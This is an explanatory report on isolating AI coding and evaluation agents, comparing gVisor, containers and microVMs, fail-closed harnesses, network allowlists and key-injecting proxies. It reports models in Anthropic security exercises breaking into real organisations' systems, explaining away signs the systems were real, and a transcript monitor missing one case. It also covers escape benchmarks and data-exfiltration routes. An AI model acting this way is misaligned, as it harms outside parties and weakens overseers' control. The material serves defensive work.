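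### Why gVisor can look worse from inside

Some testers inspect the sandbox's settings instead of trying to cross its boundary. With gVisor, this can lead them to report an opening that doesn't exist, because gVisor imitates controls that look open from inside the sandbox but don't affect the host.

Suppose a script gives a sandbox one point for each of three signs of isolation: programs can't create a user namespace, they can't write to the file that triggers emergency kernel actions, and the process status shows an active seccomp filter. According to METR, these controls are locked down in an ordinary container and appear open in gVisor. The container would get three points and gVisor none, although only the container's system calls go straight to the host's kernel. A fixture would also get three points if its programmer had hard-coded the expected values.

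METR's rule is to judge whether the agent reached the host. A tester can apply it by putting a dummy file on a disposable host, outside anything the sandbox shares, and checking from the host whether the file has changed. The same principle applies to the five probes, so most of the evidence in the table above comes from places the agent doesn't control.

### Refusing to run without a control

A test suite can't help if the harness later starts a job without the protection that the team tested, so the harness has to fail closed, refusing to run the job when that protection is unavailable. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the opposite default, called "graceful fallback". If Anthropic's sandbox-runtime is unavailable or lacks the system privileges it needs, GitLab runs the agent's job without it and prints a warning, unless the user has made the sandbox mandatory.

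METR promises that Hawk's `strict` level "never quietly runs without one of its controls". If a task requests internet access that the evaluation doesn't allow, Hawk refuses to start it and names the setting in the error. It also refuses a task that supplies its own name server, turns off its network rules, or adds test items while running. If the cluster has no hardened runtime, Hawk refuses the run rather than use an ordinary container.

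Inspect's `local` provider would run the agent's commands beside the evaluation's own credentials. Hawk rejects it at every level, with no way to opt out. Hawk also disables the provider itself, so a task can't avoid the check by switching to `local` halfway through.

Where the refusal happens also matters, because Hawk's runner, the program that drives the evaluation, loads the task's code too. METR assumes that this code could bypass any check in the runner. The runner's own checks are there to give users quick, readable error messages. The decisive check happens in Kubernetes' own control service, which examines each pod's final definition before accepting it.

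Hawk fails closed, rejecting any pod setting that METR's developers haven't reviewed. A new version of Kubernetes or one of its add-ons can therefore block harmless work until someone approves a new field. A refused update can also prevent an old job from finishing its clean-up. Hawk usually refuses work when the evaluation starts rather than when the user submits it, so METR recommends a small trial run before a large one.

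Under `strict`, the evaluation's list of permitted hosts replaces the task's own list, and Hawk drops any task host that isn't on it without an error. If the task needs a dropped host, its connections fail, and a scorer that doesn't check for failed connections could count them as wrong answers. A positive control for each host the task needs would catch this before the run. The sandbox's network rules also don't cover tools that run on a model provider's servers, such as web search. METR advises treating these as internet access and leaving them off in high-risk evaluations.

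Inspect applies the same principle to a single operation. Under UK AISI's rule, a provider that can't write a file as the requested user must report an error before writing anything. Suppose a harness tells a provider to write `results.txt` as the user `agent`, but the provider can only act as root. If the provider wrote the file before reporting the error, it might already have done damage, since `results.txt` could be a link to a file that only root may change.

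For older providers that haven't adopted this rule, Inspect itself rejects calls that name a user, while other calls work as before. A provider test should include a request for an unsupported user and check that the error appears and the file hasn't changed.

### A seven-layer score for sandboxes

"Sandboxed" can mean anything from a read-only folder to a microVM, which makes products hard to compare. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project published in March 2026, proposes a common scale. It divides sandboxing into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

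- 0 means no enforcement.
- 1 means cooperative enforcement, which a program can ignore, such as a variable that asks it to use a proxy.
- 2 means that other software enforces the rule.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and the program can't undo it.
- 4 means that the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox, for instance because it has no network device.

A second number, from 0 to 3, measures granularity, or how finely the user can set the control. A 1 means an on/off switch, and a 3 means separate rules for each resource. The scores for a product's seven layers form its "fingerprint". In the table, "4.1" means a strength of 4 and a granularity of 1, and a dash means the layer is missing. Warden is a separate tool that adds controls on credentials and actions.

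| Layer | Question | E2B | Claude Code, run locally | E2B with Warden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 2. Resource limits | Can it exhaust processor, memory or disk? | 4.2 | – | 4.2 |
| 3. Files | What can it read, write or delete? | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 4. Network | What can it contact? | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 5. Credentials | Can it see or leak secrets? | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
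| 6. Actions | Can it perform destructive operations? | – | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 7. Records | Can people see what it did? | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The taxonomy also lists seven threats and the layers that defend against each. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, gives the rule for data theft, which requires a strength of at least 2 for files, network and credentials. E2B scores 4 for files and 2 for network, but it fails because it scores only 1 for credentials, since programs in its sandbox can read secrets from environment variables. Adding Warden raises the credentials score to 2, so the combination passes.

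The fingerprint is much more informative than calling a product "isolated". According to georgebuilds, the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, which gives a false sense of security. The fingerprint makes the open network and readable credentials easy to spot.

The score for a combination of two products is the better of their scores at each layer, which is too optimistic because the products may not work together or may not both cover all of the agent's actions. For example, Bubblewrap fails inside METR's Nitro Sandbox, so the two can't be used together to get their combined score. The scores also describe what a product can do, which may differ from how someone has set it up. E2B gets a 2 for network control, but its sandboxes can reach the whole internet unless the developer restricts them.

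By the same logic, an in-memory shell could get a 4 for files, because the developer's real files don't exist inside it. That score would be fair for the shell but would not apply to the container that replaces it in production.

georgebuilds labels the taxonomy version 1.0, pending community review. The project has scored 26 products, but TechRadar's author notes that nearly all the scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. He also misses a layer for what happens after containment fails, such as replacing stolen credentials, and a measure of how quickly an alarm reaches a person. When he tried to score the environment behind the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the public accounts left out most of what he needed.

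The project includes a probe for checking a product's claims against a running sandbox. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, a separate tool, has a similar purpose. Scores from such tools would be more useful than the current ones if they were reported with positive controls and the configuration tested.

### Anthropic's open test environments

If nobody checks that a test environment is closed, a model can reach real systems from inside it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during security exercises. In these exercises, a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. Irregular, an outside company that runs evaluations for Anthropic, had provided the environments.

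Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break through any barrier to reach it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. The models were also running without the safeguards against misuse that Anthropic adds to its released models, which is normal for such tests but makes the environment's isolation more important.

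In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. Many of the reviewed runs may have had no open connection, but a tester could still probably watch hundreds of runs without seeing anything wrong. Sending a request from each machine to a test server would have taken far less effort and could have revealed the connection before the exercise began.

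The review also missed some transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged. It found no further cases as serious as those four. All four took place in evaluations by the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets this as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. The Record reported criticism that Irregular's post disclosed much less than UK AISI had disclosed about an incident in its own tests.

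Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the evaluations and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. The machines with open internet access included some that the model reached during the exercise, so a probe should run from each machine the agent might use, not just the one where it starts.

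A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models and then resumed them under new rules. By default, the sandbox can connect only to the model's interface, the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox, and someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic has also moved its riskier internal tests to stronger isolation and added a monitor that can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs.

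Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real evaluation. The model should be closely supervised, have no internet access and ideally run inside a second sandbox. A capable model may find gaps that the five probes miss because the test's author didn't think of them. Partners have to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target may start looking elsewhere.

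Under another new rule, Anthropic wants boundaries in prompts written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

The environment's share of the blame is still in dispute, even within Anthropic's own accounts. In July, the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that strong claim about the models' beliefs. It now thinks that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that the models were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It still believes the incidents wouldn't have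 happened if the environments had been closed as intended. METR has agreed to conduct an independent investigation.

Anthropic also simulated one of the exercises to study the models' behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply outside the simulation. The rates are useful for comparing models, but a simulation like this can't test a partner's network because it replaces that network with a simulated one.

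Monitors that read transcripts have a related weakness. When Anthropic tried one type on the original incidents, it missed the case involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A firewall log would have shown the outgoing connections regardless of what the model wrote. However, the new blocking monitor, which acts during the run, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

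Checking that a sandbox is closed helps only when it is meant to be closed. On 4 August, UK AISI reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the model was deliberately given internet access. For tests of unreleased models that need such access, Anthropic now works with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted targets.

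## Whether a shared kernel is a strong enough boundary

Bubblewrap and ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so they are safe only if that kernel has no flaws that sandboxed code can reach. Tests of a provider's ordinary rules aren't designed to find unknown kernel flaws. gVisor and microVMs put another kernel between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel.

Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of Sandlock's threat model, while Narasimha argues that a single flaw is enough to escape an ordinary container. These positions can both be right, but they disagree about how often a hostile program will have a usable flaw and how much it's worth giving up to guard against that.

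### Counting what a hostile program can reach

A sandbox's attack surface is the privileged code that a program inside it can reach. Any of that code may contain a flaw, so advocates of a separate kernel want the program to reach as little of it as possible.

In *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products on one Linux server in May 2026, using each product's default settings. They read the filters that limit which system calls can reach the host's kernel. They then checked for 14 kernel features that past attacks have used and 28 details that could identify the host, such as its processor model or a disk's serial number.

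| Product | Boundary | Host system calls allowed | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 | 1 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | No filter | 11 | 10 |

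Docker's default filter allows 361 system calls. Daytona lacks even that protection because it starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns the filter off.

The designs differ more than the counts of 361 and 55 suggest. A hostile program in a container can make the 361 calls itself. In Firecracker, only the virtual machine monitor can make the 55, so an attacker has to take over the monitor first.

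The feature counts are harder to interpret. Two of the three microVM products appear no better than the container, but a program in a microVM mostly reaches these features in its own guest kernel, where a flaw gives the attacker control of the guest, not the host.

An older measure nearly reverses the ranking. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) counted the functions each platform used inside the host's kernel and weighted them by how likely attackers were to exploit them. Firecracker called into the host's kernel more than any other platform, and gVisor and Kata also scored higher than regular containers. Cloud Hypervisor, a virtual machine monitor like Firecracker, used very few functions. According to the study, its measure captures the width of the attack surface but not the number of barriers in front of it.

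These counts don't measure how many flaws are in the code that remains reachable. Firecracker has the tightest filter in the table, yet it had two serious flaws in 2026, both in code that a filter can't remove without breaking the product.

Advocates of a separate kernel also disagree about gVisor. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor's isolation below Kata's because it still relies on the host's operating system. But microVMs also rely on the host's operating system, through KVM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assessed five products and gave only gVisor an unqualified rating for resisting escapes, partly because its developers search so thoroughly for flaws.

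### The published vulnerability records

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the vulnerabilities published in the 24 months to 20 May 2026. "Escape" in the table includes flaws that could lead to an escape, even if nobody has demonstrated a complete one. Fuzzing searches for bugs automatically by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs.

| Software | Published | Escapes | Other classes | Public fuzzing |
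|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | About 3,500 | Not classified | Not classified | Continuous |
| runc | 4 | 4 | None | Two narrow tests |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Two leaks of host information, one flaw confined to the sandbox | Continuous |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | One leak of host information | 18 tests, which the project compiles but doesn't run |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None | None |

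The types of flaw are more informative than the totals. All four runc flaws could let a program escape its container, as could 13 of the 16 in runc's whole history. Several involve the same kind of mistake in how runc sets up a container's file system. None of gVisor's three flaws allowed that kind of escape to the host.

A container also inherits the host kernel's flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe three kernel vulnerabilities, each with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. A container is directly exposed to all three. A microVM is exposed only through its guest kernel, which the operator can choose and update separately. gVisor is largely unaffected.

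The kernel's total covers all its drivers and file systems, most of which a given sandbox never uses, so the totals don't show that the kernel is more than a thousand times as dangerous as Firecracker. The kernel total also keeps growing after the period it covers, because the kernel's developers file many entries late. The count for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 between two checks six weeks apart.

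Severity scores are also uncertain. Firecracker's two flaws scored 8.7 and 6.0. Cloud Hypervisor's possible escape scored 8.9, and its information leak scored 7.2 in one database and 9.1 in another because the two entries differ on whether an attacker needs local access. With only two to four flaws per product, one new disclosure could change how the products rank.

Differences in scrutiny distort the comparison further. libkrun may have no recorded flaws only because few people have looked for them. It has no public fuzzing, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of its flaws, so they leave it out of their ranking. gVisor's record has a different bias. Its developers released fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the public entries appeared. Flaws that fuzzing catches early may never get an entry, so a thorough search can reduce the number of recorded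 flaws.

Fuzz tests also have to run to be useful. Cloud Hypervisor already had a fuzz test for the component that contained the possible escape, but an outside auditor found the flaw by hand.

The comparison doesn't cover language runtimes. The two Wasmtime flaws from April 2026 would count as a possible escape and a leak, and Cloudflare considers security bugs more common in V8 than in hypervisors. Runtimes can also fail to share a machine's resources fairly, and a malicious module can exploit this without breaking any memory rule. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) measured how such a module affected the host's processor time, file access and network speed under Wasmtime 24.0.0 and Wasmer 4.3.2.

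For an operator, the version in use can matter more than the design. In May 2026, arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days and had missed 12 releases, including the fixes for both flaws in the table. E2B's default Firecracker version for self-hosting customers was 399 days old and lacked the fix for Firecracker's more severe flaw. The version in E2B's hosted service wasn't public. Daytona's default installation included every runc fix. The products may have updated since then, but a known escape undermines the protection that a microVM's separate kernel is meant to provide. Daytona still exposed the host's kernel to every program it ran, so its prompt updates didn't make it the safer choice for hostile code.

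AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced a container-breakout benchmark in 2026. It reports that advanced models could reliably escape badly configured containers when asked to, but that none solved the hardest tasks and every successful escape used an already published flaw.

### What a separate kernel costs

According to *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a credible benchmark needs identical hardware, equal shares of processor and memory, and a record of the software versions. Few published comparisons meet this standard, and many come from vendors.

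Reported start-up times depend heavily on how they are measured. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper by the sandbox vendor Edera, reports 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. The Firecracker figure is about 19 times the 125 milliseconds that AWS reported in 2020. Edera has an interest in the comparison because it competes with Firecracker, but Edera and AWS probably also timed different things.

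System calls need not be slower in a virtual machine than in a container that shares the host's kernel, although their overhead is a common argument against virtual machines. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) timed one of the simplest calls, a request for the process ID, on a single AMD server with Linux 6.7. The call took 96 nanoseconds in a Kata-style container, where the guest kernel could answer without leaving the virtual machine, and 404 in runc, where it went to the host's kernel. Protections against Spectre-style attacks, which were turned on in the host's kernel, accounted for about 300 nanoseconds of the difference, so without them the two times would have been about equal.

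This result is fairly credible because it doesn't favour the researchers' own runtime, which took 107 nanoseconds. But they didn't measure Firecracker or gVisor, and a process-ID request is easy for a guest to handle. Calls that need the real disk or network take longer.

The performance overhead of microVMs rises sharply when a company runs them inside virtual machines rented from a cloud provider, because every exit from the inner machine must also pass through the provider's hypervisor. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this nesting more than doubled container start-up time and cut the throughput of some disk- and network-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3. These results support Tencent's decision to use gVisor on rented machines.

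Memory is a larger concern for a service with many agents. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, an ordinary container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them needed about 100 GB. Firecracker's own 5 MB would add little to that, but a separate kernel makes it harder for the host to reclaim memory the agent has stopped using.

Wu and colleagues watched Claude Code work on software bugs and found that its memory use rose and fell in bursts. Virtual machines often receive memory in 2 MB blocks, which are faster to manage than the usual 4 KB ones. On average, the larger blocks used 23% more memory than the agent needed. If the same share applied to the 512 containers, they would use about 23 GB more than they needed.

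gVisor slows disk reads and new network connections. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of healthcare agents on Kubernetes, gives the overhead as roughly 20 to 40% for sequential reads and 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection. The deployment's model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the connection delay. A build that reads thousands of files would slow down more noticeably.

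*Airlock* (2026) measured how much its own agent sandbox slowed whole tasks on a benchmark called WildClawBench, with six runs per task. Local system time rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but total time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent over 70% of the total waiting for the model. Network-heavy tool calls slowed by 39% and memory-heavy ones by 20%, while the speed of disk-heavy ones didn't change.

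That 7% would be higher with a faster model. If the model responded twice as fast and the sandbox stayed the same, the added 5.7 seconds would be about 10% of the total.

### One laptop and many tenants

The usual compromise is to accept a shared kernel on a laptop but not on a cloud host. The case against sharing one on a cloud host is well supported. *Tide* (2026), a paper on memory use in agent microVMs, explains that one host serves agents from many customers, so they need a stronger boundary between them than a shared-kernel container can offer. An attacker can open an account, run his own code beside other customers' code, and keep trying to escape, all without hijacking anyone's agent. One escape could expose every customer on the machine. Even Wang and Zheng, who built a sandbox for the host's own kernel, would use microVMs in this setting.

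A separate kernel can also keep one customer's workload from slowing down another's. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a program for 80 minutes and added a memory-intensive neighbouring workload every ten minutes, up to seven. Under runc and gVisor, the program slowed down as neighbours were added. Under Firecracker, it was slower just after start-up, but the neighbours had no visible effect after that.

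Hosted microVMs still leave some gaps. In the design that *Tide* describes, the harness runs inside the microVM with the agent, so the boundary protects other customers but not the harness's approval rules. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) also describes timing leaks between containers and between virtual machines that share stored data on one host. gVisor has this problem too, because sandboxes started from the same image may use the same underlying files. Separate copies for each customer should reduce the leak but take up more disk space and memory.

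The laptop half of the compromise is weaker, although an attacker who hijacks Ana's agent seldom needs a kernel flaw. The agent can already change her project and, under a loose policy, read her keys. Tightening that policy probably protects her more than a second kernel would.

However, code can be just as hostile when a server has only one user. Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed a single operator running hostile code on his own server, and judged each product on four criteria. Daytona passed on receiving fixes promptly, but failed on resisting escapes, hiding details of the host, and letting the operator add protections. Because Daytona turns off Docker's normal protections, it is a poor stand-in for a carefully configured container, and the study included neither bubblewrap nor Landlock. Still, a laboratory that tests a dangerous model on its own server has good reason to want a separate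 kernel, even though it is the only tenant.

How strong the boundary needs to be depends on how hard the code is likely to try to escape and what it would reach if it did. The number of users is only a rough guide to both. A laptop that holds the signing keys for widely used software may need the stronger boundary, even though only one person uses it.

### A weaker boundary that stays on

Advocates of kernel restrictions can also reply that a sandbox doesn't protect users who leave it off. They can add that some sandboxes lack features that make daily use convenient, since three of the five that Prasakis compared passed only 12 of 23 capability tests.

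A kernel-level sandbox can stop more attacks than a microVM if developers use it more often. Suppose that out of 1,000 hostile commands, 950 try only things that both sandboxes forbid, and 50 exploit a kernel flaw that only the microVM protects against. A kernel-level sandbox that is active for 90% of the commands would stop 855 of them. A microVM that is active for 40% would stop 400, and it would have to be active for more than 85.5% to stop more than the kernel-level sandbox.

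The result reverses if attackers adapt. If 600 of the 1,000 commands exploited a kernel flaw, the kernel-level sandbox would stop 360 and the microVM would still stop 400. Developers can't assume the share of kernel attacks will stay low, because most attackers use the easiest route, and closing the easy routes pushes them towards the kernel.

The reply also depends on the weaker sandbox always being on. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but Claude Code's users have to turn theirs on. A microVM can be the default too, as it was in the first version of Claude Cowork. The argument therefore supports good defaults more than it supports a shared kernel. It is almost irrelevant to a cloud service, where the operator chooses the boundary for every customer.

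Developers can also combine kernel restrictions with microVMs. A harness could apply the restrictions to every command and start a microVM when the agent works on an unfamiliar repository or installs packages from unknown publishers.

### Evidence that would settle it

For laptops, the most useful evidence would be a collection of real incidents that records how each attack succeeded. If nearly all of them used access that the policy allowed, a second kernel would have prevented few of them. The case for microVMs would be much stronger if a sizeable share exploited kernel flaws.

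A company could also randomly assign its developers to a kernel-level sandbox or a microVM, each turned on by default, and count how many in each group had switched it off or moved work outside it after three months. If developers in the microVM group did so no more often, inconvenience would no longer be a good reason to choose the weaker boundary.

For clouds, an equal search for escapes from each design should replace the vulnerability records. One team would spend the same time and budget on a well-configured container, gVisor and each of at least two microVMs, all fully patched and on the same hardware. The team should also look for leaks between customers, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov excluded. The search would have to be long enough to find something, since finding nothing in a week would be little evidence about any of the designs.

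The cost test would run the same thousand agent tasks at once on each system, on physical servers and on rented virtual machines. It should measure start-up time, peak memory, disk speed and total cost per finished task. For hostile tenants, any savings could count in favour of a shared kernel only if it held up about as well as a microVM in the search.

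## Network access, credentials and output that leaves the sandbox

Even if an agent runs in a microVM that nobody can break out of, it can leak data when the microVM has an open internet connection and holds the key to a customer database. A hijacked agent can copy the database and send it away without trying to escape. An ordinary container with no network access and no keys would prevent this unless the agent found a kernel flaw.

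What a sandbox can reach arguably matters more than the choice of kernel boundary. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls network control mandatory and a separate kernel only recommended. The guidance comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

A network rule restricts an agent only while the agent can't control whatever enforces it. If the host's kernel enforces the rule, an agent that takes over that kernel can remove the rule. On Hawk's restricted Kata networks, METR puts the proxy outside the virtual machine, so an agent with full control of the guest still can't add an allowed destination.

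### How an allowlist handles one download

Suppose the agent needs a Python library, and the policy allows only `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, the two hosts that serve Python packages.

1. The sandbox starts with no route to the internet. The package installer can reach only the proxy.
2. The installer needs an address for `pypi.org`. Normally it would ask a name server, but a name lookup is itself a message that can travel to an outside server, so a sandbox that blocks everything else can still leak data this way. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted name servers. On Hawk's restricted Kata networks, a name resolves to a placeholder address, and the program never needs the real one.
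3. The proxy compares the requested host and port with the allowlist. At Hawk's `strict` level, a named host has to match exactly and is open only on ports 80 and 443, the standard web ports.
4. If the request passes, the proxy looks up the real address, connects to the server and relays the data. It can also log the request.

If the new library then tries to contact an unlisted server, the proxy refuses at the third step.

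Exact names matter because a wildcard such as `*.example.com` also admits hosts that the policy's author doesn't know about. Hawk rejects wildcards at the `strict` level. At the `standard` level, a task on the restricted Kata networks may use them, except for domains under which anyone can register a name, as in `*.co.uk`.

The policy also has to cover programs that ignore the proxy settings. These Kata networks send those programs' web traffic through the same proxy. Permitting an internet host doesn't give the sandbox access to anything inside METR's own cluster, so it still can't contact other sandboxes or the service that manages them.

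### Where an allowed service can send data

An allowlist controls only the first server the sandbox contacts. If that server can fetch pages, store files or forward messages, the sandbox can reach whatever the server reaches. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns that blocking outbound internet access does not necessarily eliminate egress.

| Allowed service | Why the agent needs it | What else it makes possible | Narrower arrangement |
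|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror that downloads on request | Installing libraries | Traffic to any server the mirror can contact | A fixed set of packages on a mirror with no internet connection |
| Code-hosting site | Downloading source code | Uploading files to a stranger's repository | A copy that the harness downloads before the run |
| Shared file store | Reading test data | Messages between sandboxes that should be separate | A read-only copy for each sandbox |
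| Web cache | Reading documentation | Requests whose addresses carry data out | Pages saved in advance |

The narrower arrangements are less flexible, because an agent that discovers it needs another library has to wait until somebody adds it to the mirror. That is acceptable in an evaluation whose organisers know the requirements in advance, but a developer halfway through a repair will be tempted to open the network.

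Sometimes an allowed server passes on data when it isn't supposed to. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports an October 2026 flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted product, that could let an allowed server carry data to a destination the sandbox never contacted.

### A request whose key stays outside

Many services require a key with every request, but any program the agent runs can read a key stored inside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends having the runtime or the hosting service supply credentials instead of putting them in prompts, instructions, task files or generated files.

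A proxy can do this without giving the key to the agent's code at all. Suppose Ana wants a summary of unpaid orders, which are held by a payment service at the invented address `api.payments.example`. Her agent writes a script that requests them. The script has only a placeholder where the key should be:

| Part of the request | What the script sends to the proxy | What the proxy sends to the service |
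|---|---|---|
| Host | `api.payments.example` | `api.payments.example` |
| Method and path | `GET /orders?status=unpaid` | `GET /orders?status=unpaid` |
| Key | `PLACEHOLDER` | Ana's real key |

The proxy first identifies the sandbox by its connection, because the agent could write any name into the request. It fetches the key from a store outside the sandbox only after finding a rule that lets this sandbox read orders from this host. It then inserts the key into the request and sends the request over an encrypted connection. The service returns the orders, and the proxy passes them back. The log records the sandbox, the path and the result, but not the key.

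If the script sends `POST /refunds` instead, no rule matches and the proxy rejects the request without fetching the key. A malicious library can copy the placeholder to another machine, but it won't work as a key there.

If a script encrypts its request to the payment service, the proxy cannot read or change it. To give the proxy access, either the script has to send the request to it unencrypted over a local connection, or the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. In the second case, the proxy can read everything the script sends to that host, which makes the proxy a valuable target for attackers.

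The method protects the key but not the data it unlocks, so a hijacked agent can still read every unpaid order while it runs, and can send the orders out if another route out of the sandbox is open. Ana should therefore use a read-only key, and the proxy's rule should name the exact URL paths it covers. A broader rule might include a page that creates new keys or one that repeats the request's contents in its reply, and either would bring a usable key into the sandbox.

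### Files that programs outside trust

The agent's work eventually has to leave the sandbox, where other programs run some files automatically with Ana's permissions. Git hooks are one example. An editor may also start a helper program named in a project's settings, and a coding agent may run a hook whenever somebody submits a prompt. NVIDIA notes that hooks and the start-up commands of local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. Such a file in a shared repository affects everybody who copies the repository.

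Fadilpašić (2026) raises the same problem in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, asking the makers of coding agents what happens if a program outside the sandbox reads the agent's output. The sandbox may have worked perfectly and let out only a file that the policy allowed.

NVIDIA forbids agents to write any configuration file of this kind, even inside the project and with the user's approval, so Ana has to make such changes by hand. This is stricter than Cursor's rule for its own settings folder, and it creates more work for users who want the agent to maintain its own instructions.

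A ban on configuration files can't extend to build scripts and tests, because an agent often has to edit them. Besides reading the changes first or testing them in the sandbox, a company can build the product on a separate machine that holds no developer's keys. Where the output is a report or a table, the harness can collect only the expected files and reject the rest, as *FDE-Bench* does before it grades a submission. OpenAI recommends reviewing files before they leave the sandbox, especially if the agent could read private documents.

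If a report is a web page, it may load a picture from an outside server when Ana opens it. The request then comes from her browser, where the sandbox's allowlist doesn't apply. Converting the report to plain text before she opens it removes that risk.

### Tools on the model provider's servers

Some model providers offer tools that they run themselves, such as web search, code execution and connections to remote MCP servers. Suppose Ana's sandbox is offline, but her harness has turned on the provider's web search. When the model requests a search, the provider's servers run it and return the results with the model's reply. The search traffic doesn't pass through the sandbox, so the sandbox's firewall and proxy can't block it.

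A hijacked model can leak secrets through its search terms, and the pages a search returns can contain prompt injections. The harness may also send the provider an image's URL instead of the image itself, in which case the provider's server contacts that URL.

The control therefore has to apply to requests sent to the model, which METR's Hawk can do through a component called Middleman. Middleman can restrict `strict` evaluations that use restricted credentials, if the operator has turned this on. It then rejects requests for the provider's web search or page-fetching tools, requests that would give the provider's code-execution containers network access, and files identified only by an address or an ID. Images and files sent in full still work. The error names the rejected item but not the setting that would permit it, because the model under evaluation may read the error.

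Hawk applies the setting to a whole evaluation because all the evaluation's tasks share one Middleman token. A `strict` task inside a `standard` evaluation therefore has a restricted sandbox but unrestricted provider tools, and Hawk prints a warning when this happens.

### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

The Red Team assumes in its list that an attacker has hidden instructions in something a coding agent reads. The team says the three mandatory controls together block the simple attacks it has seen in practice.

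| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Keeps data in and prevents remote control of the machine |
| Block file writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Prevents the agent from leaving programs that run later without a sandbox |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Protects hooks, skills and local MCP settings |
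| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides keys and makes the machine harder to explore |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers hooks and start-up scripts as well as the agent's commands |
| Use virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | Limits the damage from kernel flaws |
| Ask the user every time an action would break an isolation rule | Recommended | Prevents one approval from covering later actions |
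| Inject secrets instead of sharing them with the agent | Recommended | Leaves no keys in the sandbox to steal |
| Manage the sandbox's life cycle | Recommended | Prevents old code and secrets from piling up |

Asking for approval every time conflicts with the finding that people stop reading frequent requests, which NVIDIA also acknowledges. NVIDIA's solution is to make requests rare. A company-wide list blocks access to the most sensitive files, and users cannot override it. The agent can work freely inside the workspace, except on configuration files. A short list allows specific exceptions, and anything else needs the user's approval.

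NVIDIA's example of an exception is reading one GitLab login key. This puts the key inside the sandbox, whereas secret injection would keep it out, so the exception is better as a fallback. The guidance also doesn't cover harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which it leaves to the user. A malicious change to Ana's ordinary source code would therefore pass all three mandatory controls.

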